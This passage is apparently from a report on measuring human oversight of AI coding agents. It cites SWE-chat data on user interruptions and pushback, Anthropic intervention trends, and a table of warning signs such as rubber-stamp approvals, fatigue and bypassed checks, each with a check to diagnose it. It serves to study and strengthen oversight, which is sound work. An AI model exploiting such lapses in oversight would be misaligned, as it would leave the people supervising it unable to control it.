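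Counting only interruptions misses most of users' objections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Interruptions were only about a tenth of the objections. This may be partly because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so the agent had often finished before anyone could react.

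These programmers were early adopters, and a language model classified their replies. Some of their objections were probably a normal part of getting code right. Still, they objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves, which suggests that people who delegate the work keep judging it.

People can also refuse an agent's work without telling it. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code the agents produced was in the versions programmers saved to their projects. The share rose to 65% when the agent wrote nearly everything, but the researchers point out that this could mean either that the code was better or that programmers checked it less. The designers of a travel assistant could count how many drafted emails people delete or rewrite, but a low count could likewise mean either good drafts or little checking.

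Counts like these are more informative alongside a measure of results. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, the fall in interventions could just as well have meant that people had stopped paying attention.

Supervising by interruption also suits programming better than most work because, as Anthropic notes, people can test and compare software before releasing it.

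### Signals and how to check them

No signal in this table proves that an interface is failing, but each is a good reason to investigate:

| Signal | Possible causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| People refuse few prompts | The actions are welcome, or people approve without reading | Ask about a random sample of approved actions |
| Refusals fall as people answer more prompts | The agent has learned what they want, or they are tired | Run a seeded test with the same planted action early and late in a session |
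| Hardly anyone uses the off switch | Few people want it, few know about it, or those who wanted it have left | Show a random group a neutral choice, and survey people who leave |
| People write very broad rules or bypass the checks | There are too many prompts, or a sandbox already contains the agent | Count the sessions in a sandbox, then reduce the prompts for a random group |
| Interruptions rise | People use fewer prompts, attempt harder tasks or have a worse agent | Compare the same people on similar tasks, with and without prompts |
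| People often undo actions they have just approved | The prompt was unclear, the agent did something else, or they changed their minds | Compare the prompt with what the agent did, and ask a few of them |
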